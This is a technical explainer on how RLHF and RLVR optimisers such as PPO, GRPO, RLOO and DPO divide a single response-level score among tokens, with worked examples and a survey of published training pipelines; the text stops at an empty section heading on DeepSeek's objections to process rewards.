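# Leaving token-level credit assignment to the optimiser in RLHF: the practice and its evidence

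## Background: one score for a whole response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an ordinary chat reply is several hundred tokens long. The training algorithm normally receives the judgement as a single number for the whole reply, and most pipelines leave the algorithm to determine how much credit or blame each token gets. Developers now also train models this way on mathematics problems and on long computer tasks, where one number may have to cover tens of thousands of tokens.

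### The three stages of RLHF

Lambert (2026) describes the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train a pretrained model, which can only continue text, on examples of questions with good answers. Next they collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, the first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because at each step it defines a probability distribution over next tokens, and they call each answer it produces during training a rollout.

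In one of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply first acknowledges the stress, then suggests practising once, picking one or two points to remember, and resting. A labeller who reads both can usually say which is better, but it is harder to say which words make it better. The second reply is warm partly because of its opening and partly because its advice is small enough to follow tonight, and the same opening would read as padding in front of useless advice. RLHF emerged for problems like this, where people can recognise quality more easily than they can specify it.

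Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model turns such pairs into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two replies and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a reply, it reads

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

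If the warm reply scores one point above the blunt one, it should win about 73% of comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the final token and outputs one number. Its training data contain one judgement per pair of replies, so they would not determine a separate score for any individual word.

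### Implicit and explicit credit assignment

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens, steps or turns of a response caused its score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, defines a token's credit as the difference between two expected scores. The first is the expected score when the text so far is continued with the token the model chose, and the second is the expected score when it is continued with a token drawn from a reference distribution. The same procedure completes the response in both cases. The credit depends on the reference distribution and the completion procedure, so the phrase "the token that earned the reward" is vague unless both are specified.

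When the reference is the policy's own distribution, this credit equals the advantage, the standard measure in reinforcement learning of how much better an action did than expected. Let $V(s)$ be the expected final score from a partial response $s$, and let $V$ of a finished response be its actual score. If no other reward arrives on the way, the token that extends $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ has the advantage

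$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

These differences add up over a whole response to the final score minus the score expected from the prompt alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replies to the panicking user score 0.4 on average. After a sympathetic first sentence, the possible continuations average 0.7. After the suggestion of a practice run they still average 0.7, and the finished reply scores 0.9. The correct credit is then 0.3 for the first sentence, 0 for the suggestion and 0.2 for the rest of the reply.

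An algorithm may estimate those differences, or it may ignore them and give every token of the reply the full 0.5. Both count as implicit credit assignment as long as developers supply only the score for the whole response. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most early RLHF, trains a value network to predict the final score from a partial response. Zhang describes PPO's credit assignment as implicit and adds that researchers still dispute how good those predictions are. RLOO and GRPO have no value network and give every token of a response the same advantage. Credit assignment becomes explicit when developers add a separate estimate of what each token, step or turn contributed. One example is a process reward, where a model trained to judge single steps of a mathematical argument scores each step as it appears.

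### A reply as many actions or as one

The last training stage has two formal descriptions. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes it at the token level as a Markov decision process, the usual model of sequential choice. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. An episode starts with a prompt from the training set and stops at a special end-of-text token. The transitions are known and deterministic, which is unusual compared with controlling a robot or playing a video game, so all the randomness in the process comes from the policy's sampling.

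The bandit view drops the sequence. In a contextual bandit, a learner sees a context, picks an action and collects a reward, and nothing it does affects the next context. Here the prompt is the context and the entire reply is the action. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, works out what follows for the tokens. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the basic policy-gradient update for one large action comes apart into a sum over small ones:

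$$R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $R(y)$ is the reward for the reply and $T$ is the reply's length in tokens. Every term contains the same $R(y)$, so an algorithm built on the bandit view changes each token's probability, but the reward gives no basis for treating one token of a reply differently from another.

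Under either view, practitioners almost always set the discount factor to 1. Most reinforcement learning uses a factor below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. With a factor of 0.99, less than one per cent of the final score would reach the first token of a 500-token reply. Lambert sees no principled reason for early tokens to count less when the score concerns the whole reply.

### The reward on the last token

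PPO, run token by token, needs a reward at every step, and the reward model provides one per reply. *Back to Basics* (2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describe the same solution. The score goes on the last token, and every token, the last included, also incurs a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning:

$$r_t = -\beta k_t \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad r_T = r(x,y) - \beta k_T, \qquad k_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

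Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before token $t$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model at the start of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used a $\beta$ of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for runs with larger reward models. Replies that hit the length limit are cut off before the end token, and reward models score them erratically. Lambert recommends giving these replies a fixed penalty instead of a score.

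"One score per response" is slightly loose, because the KL term differs from token to token. But that term measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model on a given token, not how much the token contributed to the reply. A word can incur a large penalty even if it matters most to the reply, and a word that contributes nothing can incur no penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues find an "interesting contradiction" in this set-up, in that developers learn the reward as if the reply were a single action, but then fit values and optimise token by token. This does not change the goal of training when the discount is 1, because the token rewards then add up to the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole reply's probability under the two models, the same quantity the bandit view would maximise. Cai derives the equivalence in full. However, the preference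 data do not determine how the score should be divided among the tokens. When Rafailov and colleagues write out the Bradley–Terry formula with a separate reward for each token, only the two replies' totals enter the comparison, so moving half a point from a reply's opening sentence to its closing one changes no prediction about the labellers. Any finer credit has to come from rollouts that begin alike and end with different scores, or from a network that generalises across them.

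### From machine translation to agents

People first gave feedback on single actions. In TAMER, an early system in Lambert's history of the field, they scored an agent's actions one after another. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to choose between stretches of play in Atari games. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017), Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber trained a translation system on simulated ratings of its output, which they made skewed and noisy to imitate real users. They chose an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a value predictor alongside the policy, to handle many possible actions and delayed rewards. Cai sees no marked algorithmic difference between this kind of interactive machine translation and RLHF.

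Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large pretrained models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). According to Lambert, much of the current vocabulary took shape in that paper. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They treated the reward model's output as a reward for the entire summary, but treated each token as a time step in PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used much the same setup for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), with a "bandit environment" and a KL penalty at every token. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods, making small changes to how it collected the data.

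Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also gives each response a single score, but the score comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Lambert and his colleagues coined the term for their Tülu 3 models in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek popularised the method with its R1 model. The score is often only a pass or a fail, where a reward model would have given a graded number, and the responses are longer. According to Zhang, a typical RLHF reply is about 500 tokens long, while R1's responses averaged about 23,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Many RLVR pipelines also switch off the KL penalty, as Lambert notes, so every token except the last gets a reward of zero.

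When the model is an agent, using tools over many turns, a single score has to cover much more text. In one set-up that Zhang cites, agents repairing real software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Treating each token as an action also suits agents less well, because web pages and program output enter the text between the model's turns, the model sees only part of its environment, and nobody knows the next state in advance. Zhang therefore treats each turn as an action, so credit has to be assigned both across turns and among the tokens within each turn. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sound ones afterwards, an algorithm with uniform credit penalises them all equally. Lambert thinks discounting may become relevant again in this setting, since the turns are distinct decisions with their own consequences.

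### What "it works" can mean

The claim that implicit credit assignment works has at least three meanings, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence of another.

A mathematician may mean that the update is right on average. If one sampled infinitely many responses and averaged their updates, the average would point in the direction that raises the expected score. The update from a single response can still be wrong by any amount. Suppose the warm reply to the panicking user contains the word "honestly", which did nothing for its score. The word gains probability from this reply and loses some from a bad reply that also contains it, and these changes cancel only over many samples.

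When the training budget is limited, it matters how many samples the optimiser needs to work out which tokens affected the score. An algorithm that is right on average can still be too noisy to use, and one with a small systematic error can learn faster than one with none. Training curves show how many samples an algorithm needs, but only for a particular model, task and response length.

A model can reach the target score efficiently and still pick up a habit of saying "honestly", or some more serious change in tokens that never contributed to the score. A rising score would not reveal such a change, because the change does not affect the score. Finding one does not establish its cause either. Training against a reward model that favours long answers will produce long answers even if every token receives exactly the right credit, so an experimenter who wants to attribute a change to credit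 assignment has to hold the reward fixed and vary only how the algorithm divides it among tokens.

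## How each optimiser passes the score to the tokens

PPO, the group methods RLOO and GRPO, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) can all start from the same human comparisons, but they treat the tokens of a reply differently. PPO, RLOO and GRPO turn the score into advantages. DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, rollouts or advantages, though researchers can extract a kind of token credit from the trained model.

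### PPO: credit from changing predictions

PPO's value network reads the text so far and predicts how much reward is still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward on that token. The temporal-difference error measures how far the prediction moves when the token arrives:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount $\gamma$ is normally 1 in RLHF. The value after the last token is 0 because no reward remains, so the last error is the score minus the network's final prediction. If the predictions were exact, $\delta_t$ would equal the token's advantage.

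Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out the rule that PPO uses to combine these errors. They tested it on simulated robots that learned to run and to get up off the ground. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds a token's own error to the errors of all later tokens, and shrinks the later ones by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each step of distance:

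$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

The second form lets a program start at the last token and work backwards. For example, a four-token response might score 1, with no KL penalty and a discount of 1, and the network might predict 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 before the four tokens.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
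| Prediction before the token | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.456 | 0.585 | 0.195 | 0.1 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

At λ = 0, a token gets only the change in prediction that came with it. The prediction fell from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first token, so that token gets −0.1 and PPO makes it less likely. At λ = 1, a token gets the final score minus the prediction before it, which is the sum of the errors from that token onward. The first token then gets 0.5, because the response scored 0.5 more than the network predicted at the start, and the drop to 0.4 no longer affects the result. In a response this short, λ = 0.95 gives nearly the same result as λ = 1.

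λ determines how much errors in the value network matter. At λ = 1 the network supplies only a baseline, which depends on the text before the token and not on the token itself. Schulman and colleagues show that a bad baseline makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct. However, at λ = 1 each token's advantage also varies with everything the model happened to write after it. A lower λ removes much of that variation but relies on predictions made after the token, and errors in those predictions directly change the token's credit. Suppose the jump from 0.4 to 0.8 in the example came from a confident phrase that often appears in good responses but did nothing for this one. At λ = 0 the phrase still gets 0.4, and it gets similar credit in every later rollout until the network's predictions change. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of error worse than noise, because more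 samples do not remove it and training can settle on a poor policy.

PPO therefore distributes credit, but only as well as its value network predicts. Suppose the network has learned only the average score for the prompt and predicts 0.5 at every position. The only non-zero error is then 0.5 on the last token. At λ = 1, all four tokens get 0.5, which is uniform credit. At λ = 0, the last token gets all the credit. At λ = 0.95, the four tokens get 0.43, 0.45, 0.48 and 0.5, but in a longer response a token 100 places before the end would get less than 1% of the last token's credit. Schulman and colleagues describe λ as an extra discount applied after the value function has moved reward to earlier steps, so if the value function has moved none, λ only reduces a token's credit according to its distance from the end.

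The network has no labels for individual tokens either. In the simplest version, its training target at every position is the score of the whole response, 0.73 in Lambert's example, so it can learn to separate useful text from useless text only by comparison with other rollouts. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the more common target, the GAE advantage plus the old prediction. In the four-token example at λ = 0.95, the targets are 0.956, 0.985, 0.995 and 1. At λ = 0 they would be 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so only the last position would be trained directly on the score, and the score would not affect the target before it until the next round. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) reject such one-step targets for RLHF because the reward model's score arrives only at the end.

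Developers can give the value network a head start by initialising it from the reward model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Lambert notes that his team did the same for Tülu 3. According to Shen and colleagues, some RLHF implementations also reduce noise on long responses by setting $\gamma$ slightly below 1 inside GAE, while leaving the final score undiscounted. Unlike a lower λ, a $\gamma$ below 1 introduces some bias even when the value network is perfect.

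### REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO: one advantage per response

REINFORCE, the oldest of the policy-gradient methods, multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by its score minus a baseline. *Back to Basics* gives the average of all earlier scores in training as a simple baseline. That average takes no account of how hard a prompt is, so an ordinary answer to an easy prompt can look like a success. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples several responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), compares each response with the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For $G$ responses with scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

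$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose four responses to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1. Under RLOO, a response that scored 1 is compared with the average of the other three scores, which is 1/3, so its advantage is 2/3. A response that scored 0 gets −2/3. Under GRPO, the mean and standard deviation of the four scores are both 1/2, so the advantages are 1 and −1. Every token in a response that scored 1 gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step, part of a false start the model later abandoned, or a comma.

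The two formulas differ mainly in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, and Lambert shows that its advantages equal RLOO's once multiplied by $G/(G-1)$. In the example they are 1/2 and −1/2, and multiplying by 4/3 gives 2/3 and −2/3. The division mainly changes how much each prompt counts. If only one response in four is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73, against 1 from RLOO, so lopsided groups gain weight compared with evenly split ones. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. It favours prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard problem may be just what the model should learn from. If all four responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

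Every token gets the same credit because the response has a single score, not because GRPO compares responses within a group. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO for process rewards, which assigns credit explicitly by having a second model score each reasoning step. This version normalises the step scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. For example, if a two-step solution had normalised scores of −0.5 and 1, tokens in the first step would get 0.5 and tokens in the second would get 1.

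Each method applies the KL penalty to the tokens differently. PPO includes it in each token's reward before computing advantages with GAE, so a large penalty on one token lowers the advantages of that token and the tokens before it. RLOO subtracts the total penalty over the response from the score, so a large penalty on one token lowers the advantage of every token in the response. GRPO leaves the penalty out of the advantage and adds it to the loss as a separate term, which pulls the policy back toward the reference model at each token according to how far it has moved there.

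### Why the tokens of one response still change by different amounts

Equal advantages do not produce equal updates. Most of the reasons are visible in GRPO's objective, here for one group of responses and without the KL term:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_i\,\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{G\,T_i}, \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}.$$

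$T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of each of those tokens, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses.

**Token probability.** A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model chose a token that had probability $p$, the first update pushes that token's logit in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage. With an advantage of 1, a token that had probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and one that had 0.2 gets 0.8. The update therefore falls mostly on tokens where the model was undecided. Some of these are real decisions, such as which theorem to apply, and others are arbitrary choices, such as "so" or "hence", but both kinds get the same push at equal probability.

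**Clipping.** PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses; Lambert says one to four is common. The ratio $\rho$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. In a winning response, a token's gradient becomes zero once its ratio exceeds $1+\varepsilon$; in a losing response, it becomes zero once the ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a winning response that starts at probability 0.1 gets no further push above 0.12, while one that starts at 0.9 is never clipped because its limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore stops unlikely tokens after a small absolute gain. Lambert warns that it can cut off rare but important tokens, such as a key reasoning step to which the model at first gave a low probability.

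Two newer methods change this rule but keep one advantage per response. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) gives the whole response a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If a winning response has three tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1 and 1, GRPO drops the first token's gradient at $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The geometric mean is 1.14, so GSPO would keep all three gradients at the same $\varepsilon$. CISPO caps the ratio and uses it to weight each token's gradient, so every token keeps a gradient.

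The effect of clipping depends on the training set-up. In the human-preference runs of *Back to Basics*, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and switching it off made no meaningful difference to the reward. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update after each round of sampling, which leaves every ratio at 1, so clipping should have had no effect.

**Averaging the loss.** The weight $w_i$ gives every response an equal share of the loss and divides that share equally among its tokens. In a group with one response of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, each token of the short one has a weight of 1/200 and each token of the long one 1/2,000. If both are wrong, the algorithm penalises a bad token in the long response a tenth as much as one in the short response. *DAPO* (2025) objects that this makes it hard to learn good reasoning from long responses and penalises too lightly the gibberish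 and repetition that often appear in very long ones. It averages over all the tokens in the group instead, which gives every token a weight of 1/1,100. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now average over the group's tokens, including TRL, verl and slime.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends equal weight per response, warning that equal weight per token lets long responses dominate the batch and rewards length regardless of correctness. Both descriptions of the arithmetic are right, since the 1,000-token response has ten times the total weight of the short one under *DAPO*'s rule and the same total weight under the original. Which rule makes responses longer depends partly on whether the long responses score above or below average. *PrAg-PO* claims that equal token weights lead to "fairer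 credit assignment", but this uses the term loosely, because the weight depends only on the lengths of the responses and all tokens within a response still have the same weight.

**Shared openings.** Responses to one prompt sometimes begin with the same tokens, and the updates on those tokens add up. Suppose three of the four responses above open with "Let" and score 1, 0 and 1, while the fourth opens with "The" and scores 0. Under GRPO, if the responses are equally long, "Let" gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 and "The" gets −1. The total for "Let" is three times the average advantage of the responses that begin with it, so the group gives a rough estimate of how good that opening is. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) builds on this observation. It calls the responses that share an opening a process set, and divides each token's loss by the size of its set so that common openings don't count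 more than rare ones. Here, "Let" would get 1/3 and "The" would still get −1. Once two responses have diverged, comparing them gives no further information about their later tokens.

Only the openings that responses share give any information about what a token contributed, and usually only for the first part of a response. Probability, clipping and length change the size of a token's update whether or not the token helped. Uniform credit can still train a model because, over many samples, the updates to irrelevant tokens tend to cancel out.

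### DPO: credit inside the policy

DPO trains on pairs of replies that labellers have already compared. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model. Its inventors derived it in the bandit view. Rafailov and colleagues later rederived it token by token and found that a trained DPO policy can be interpreted as assigning credit to individual tokens.

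They start from the policy that would be optimal for a given reward and KL penalty. Let $Q^*(s_t, y_t)$ be the future reward, after KL costs, if the policy chooses token $y_t$ and acts optimally from then on, and let $V^*(s_t)$ be the corresponding value before the choice. The optimal policy chooses tokens with probability

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)}{\beta}\right).$$

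The value of a choice is its immediate reward, plus a term from the KL penalty, plus the value of the text that results:

$$Q^*(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}).$$

Taking the logarithm of the first equation and substituting the second gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

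In DPO, a token's log-ratio, scaled by $\beta$, equals the token's reward plus the resulting change in optimal value. This has the same form as PPO's temporal-difference error, but it uses the true value for the optimal policy instead of a learned prediction for the current one. DPO needs no separate network to represent this value.

To illustrate the formula, suppose the reference model starts a two-word reply with "Thank" or "Hey", each with probability 1/2, and continues with "you" or "there", again each with probability 1/2. "Thank you" scores 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3), the other three replies score 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy generates "Thank" with probability 2/3 and then "you" with probability 3/4. The log-ratios are log(4/3) = 0.29 for "Thank" and log(3/2) = 0.41 for "you", so both words get credit even though the score arrives only at the end. The log-ratios add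 up to 0.69, which is the reply's score (1.10) minus the optimal value of the prompt (0.41).

DPO's loss, however, contains only such totals. For a preferred reply $y^w$ and a rejected reply $y^l$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\right).$$

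The value of the prompt cancels in the DPO loss because both replies answer the same prompt. Suppose the data contain one comparison, in which "Thank you" beats "Hey there". The optimal policy gives the replies totals of 0.69 and −0.41, a difference of 1.10. A policy that says "Thank" with probability 3/4 and leaves the second word at 1/2 gives them 0.41 and −0.69, again a difference of 1.10. The two policies have the same loss, but the second gives "you" no credit. A comparison between "Thank you" and "Thank there" would distinguish them, since the optimal policy gives a difference of 1.10 and the other gives none. The quality of DPO's credit assignment therefore depends on the training data, as Rafailov and colleagues also conclude.

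DPO also spreads credit uniformly within each reply. Its update multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in the preferred reply by the same positive number, and that of every token in the rejected reply by the negative of that number. If both replies start with the same words, the updates on those words cancel, so the update comes entirely from the text after the shared opening.

The token formula is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it holds for any language model and some token reward, so it cannot be used to distinguish a policy with good credit assignment from one with bad credit assignment. It also does not determine a unique reward for each token. Take any function of the text so far that equals 0 at the end of the text. If the change in this function at each token is added to that token's reward, the optimal policy and the predicted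 preferences stay the same. This is the reward shaping that Schulman and colleagues describe for GAE.

A token with a negative log-ratio may still be one that labellers liked. The log-ratio, averaged over tokens drawn from the reference model, must be negative whenever the policy has moved away from that model. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why DPO often makes preferred replies less likely in absolute terms, especially when developers first fine-tuned the reference model on those replies.

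KLQ, a method from Brown and colleagues, applies the same relation during online training. It defines the value of a token as its scaled log-ratio plus the output of a value network, and fits that sum to GAE-style targets from fresh rollouts. Brown and colleagues prove that its updates match those of a modified PPO that penalises large policy changes instead of clipping them. KLQ trains the log-ratio towards an estimate of the token's advantage, so the credit a token receives depends on value predictions, as it does in PPO.

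To see whether DPO learns useful token credit in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries. In their main example, the writer of a post had received an offer of 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to give the offer as 250,000 and the job as a management position, and coloured each token by its log-ratio. The altered tokens stood out while the others kept similar values, and the second error was still visible after the first.

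This suggests that a model can learn something about parts of a reply from judgements of whole replies. But the researchers call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study. They planted the two errors themselves, and both plainly contradict the post. The examples don't show how often the log-ratios identify erroneous tokens, or whether this credit made the model learn faster or better.

Rafailov and colleagues also report indirect numerical evidence. They derive that searching for the most probable reply under a DPO policy amounts to searching with an optimal value function. They tried this with beam search, which keeps several partial replies at once and extends the most probable ones. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five partial replies raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. With more than five, the summaries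 became far longer and the win rate fell. The gain fits their account, but beam search can also improve models that have had no preference training, so the gain does not show that DPO had learned which tokens mattered.

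## Published training pipelines and the reasons their builders give

Developers who publish their methods nearly always score whole responses during reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as usual in RLHF, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) sets up PPO the same way for outcome rewards.

### From InstructGPT to the reports of 2026

Lambert describes several standard recipes. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts and ran PPO on 31,000. Meta put Llama 2 (2023) through five rounds of RLHF, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Lambert's team trained Tülu 3 on about a million preference pairs, then ran RLVR briefly on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek gave RLVR a much larger role in R1. After some initial fine-tuning, it trained the model on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off,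 then fine-tuned it on about 800,000 filtered samples. In a final mixed round, programs checked answers to reasoning problems and reward models scored general replies.

Many newer pipelines end with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies a target for every token the student writes. The table includes those in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The advantage estimator for Kimi K2 comes from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026).

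| Model | What receives a score | How the score becomes an advantage | Signal for single steps or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Whole reply, from a reward model | PPO with a value network | KL penalty only |
| Llama 2 | Whole reply, from a helpfulness or safety reward model | PPO with a value network | KL penalty only |
| Tülu 3 | Pairs of whole replies, then checked answers | No advantages in DPO; PPO with a value network in RLVR | KL penalty only |
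| DeepSeek-R1 | Whole response, from a program or a reward model | GRPO | KL penalty only |
| Kimi K2 | Whole response or episode | Score minus the average for the prompt | No step reward |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Whole response or episode, from tests, checkers or a judge model | Group average, as in GRPO | Teacher's target for each token, added to the outcome advantage |
| GLM-5 | Whole response or episode, mostly pass or fail in reasoning tasks | GRPO; score minus group average for agents | Teacher's target for each token, in a final stage without outcome rewards |
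| DeepSeek-V4 | Whole response or episode, from rules, tests or a judge model | GRPO for each specialist | Teacher's target for each token, in a final stage without outcome rewards |

The source of the score has changed far more than the amount of text it covers. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has replaced the reward model that output only a number with the policy itself, which uses a rubric to reason about a response. DeepSeek trains the policy's ability to respond and its ability to judge together. Xiaomi's judge models also follow detailed rubrics and produce what Xiaomi calls granular rewards. These rewards distinguish between criteria but not between passages, so a low mark for tone would still apply to the whole reply.

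Developers also include other goals in the same scalar reward. DeepSeek trains V4 to reason at three levels of effort and applies a different length penalty for each. Under GRPO, such a penalty lowers the advantage of every token in a long response equally, which also leaves the optimiser to distinguish superfluous passages from useful ones.

GLM-5's reasoning stage excludes some tokens from the update for a numerical reason. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two, Z.ai drops the token, whether or not it helped to solve the problem.

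According to Lambert, OLMo 2 and SmolLM used the Tülu 3 recipe, while Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's earlier MiMo 7B followed R1. If many developers use one score per response, it is partly because they started from the same few published recipes.

### What closed laboratories do not disclose

The open reports do not cover the strongest models. In the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI acknowledges that its newest open model trails two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lambert writes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. He says that ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but outsiders do not have a complete recipe that would show how finely these companies divide rewards or which advantage estimator they use.

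Developers of newer closed models may score steps in some domains and whole episodes in others, so the evidence that the practice is widespread comes from open models and older closed ones such as InstructGPT.

### Labels for whole responses

Whole responses were originally scored because people find it natural to judge them. Lambert also sees an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce each token of a particular answer. RLHF instead teaches the model which kinds of answer are better and which to avoid, without prescribing the wording.

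A developer who has only whole-response scores can still estimate how much a step contributed. Suppose a model has half finished a mathematics problem. The developer samples eight continuations from that point, and six reach the right answer. After the model's next step, the developer samples eight more, and only two succeed. The estimated chance of success has fallen from 0.75 to 0.25, so the step gets a credit of −0.5. This method needs no new human labels, but it takes a lot of computing. Sampling eight continuations after each step of a 20-step solution adds 160 partial responses, and each estimate would still have a standard error of around 0.15.

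Zhang's main condition for such a comparison to measure a step's effect is that both branches start from the same state. For a mathematics solution, restoring the text is nearly enough, although feeding it back into the model can add some noise. For an agent, the developer must also restore files, running programs and anything else the agent may have changed. Moonshot lists persistent sandbox states among the infrastructure it built for Kimi K3, and such saved states would make restarts easier.

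Some developers already mark parts of responses at an earlier stage of training. In the supervised fine-tuning of GLM-5, Z.ai kept erroneous segments in the examples but excluded them from the loss. This let the model learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. Z.ai evidently had some way of finding those segments, so the lack of finer labels is at least partly due to cost and reliability.

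### DeepSeek's objections to process rewards

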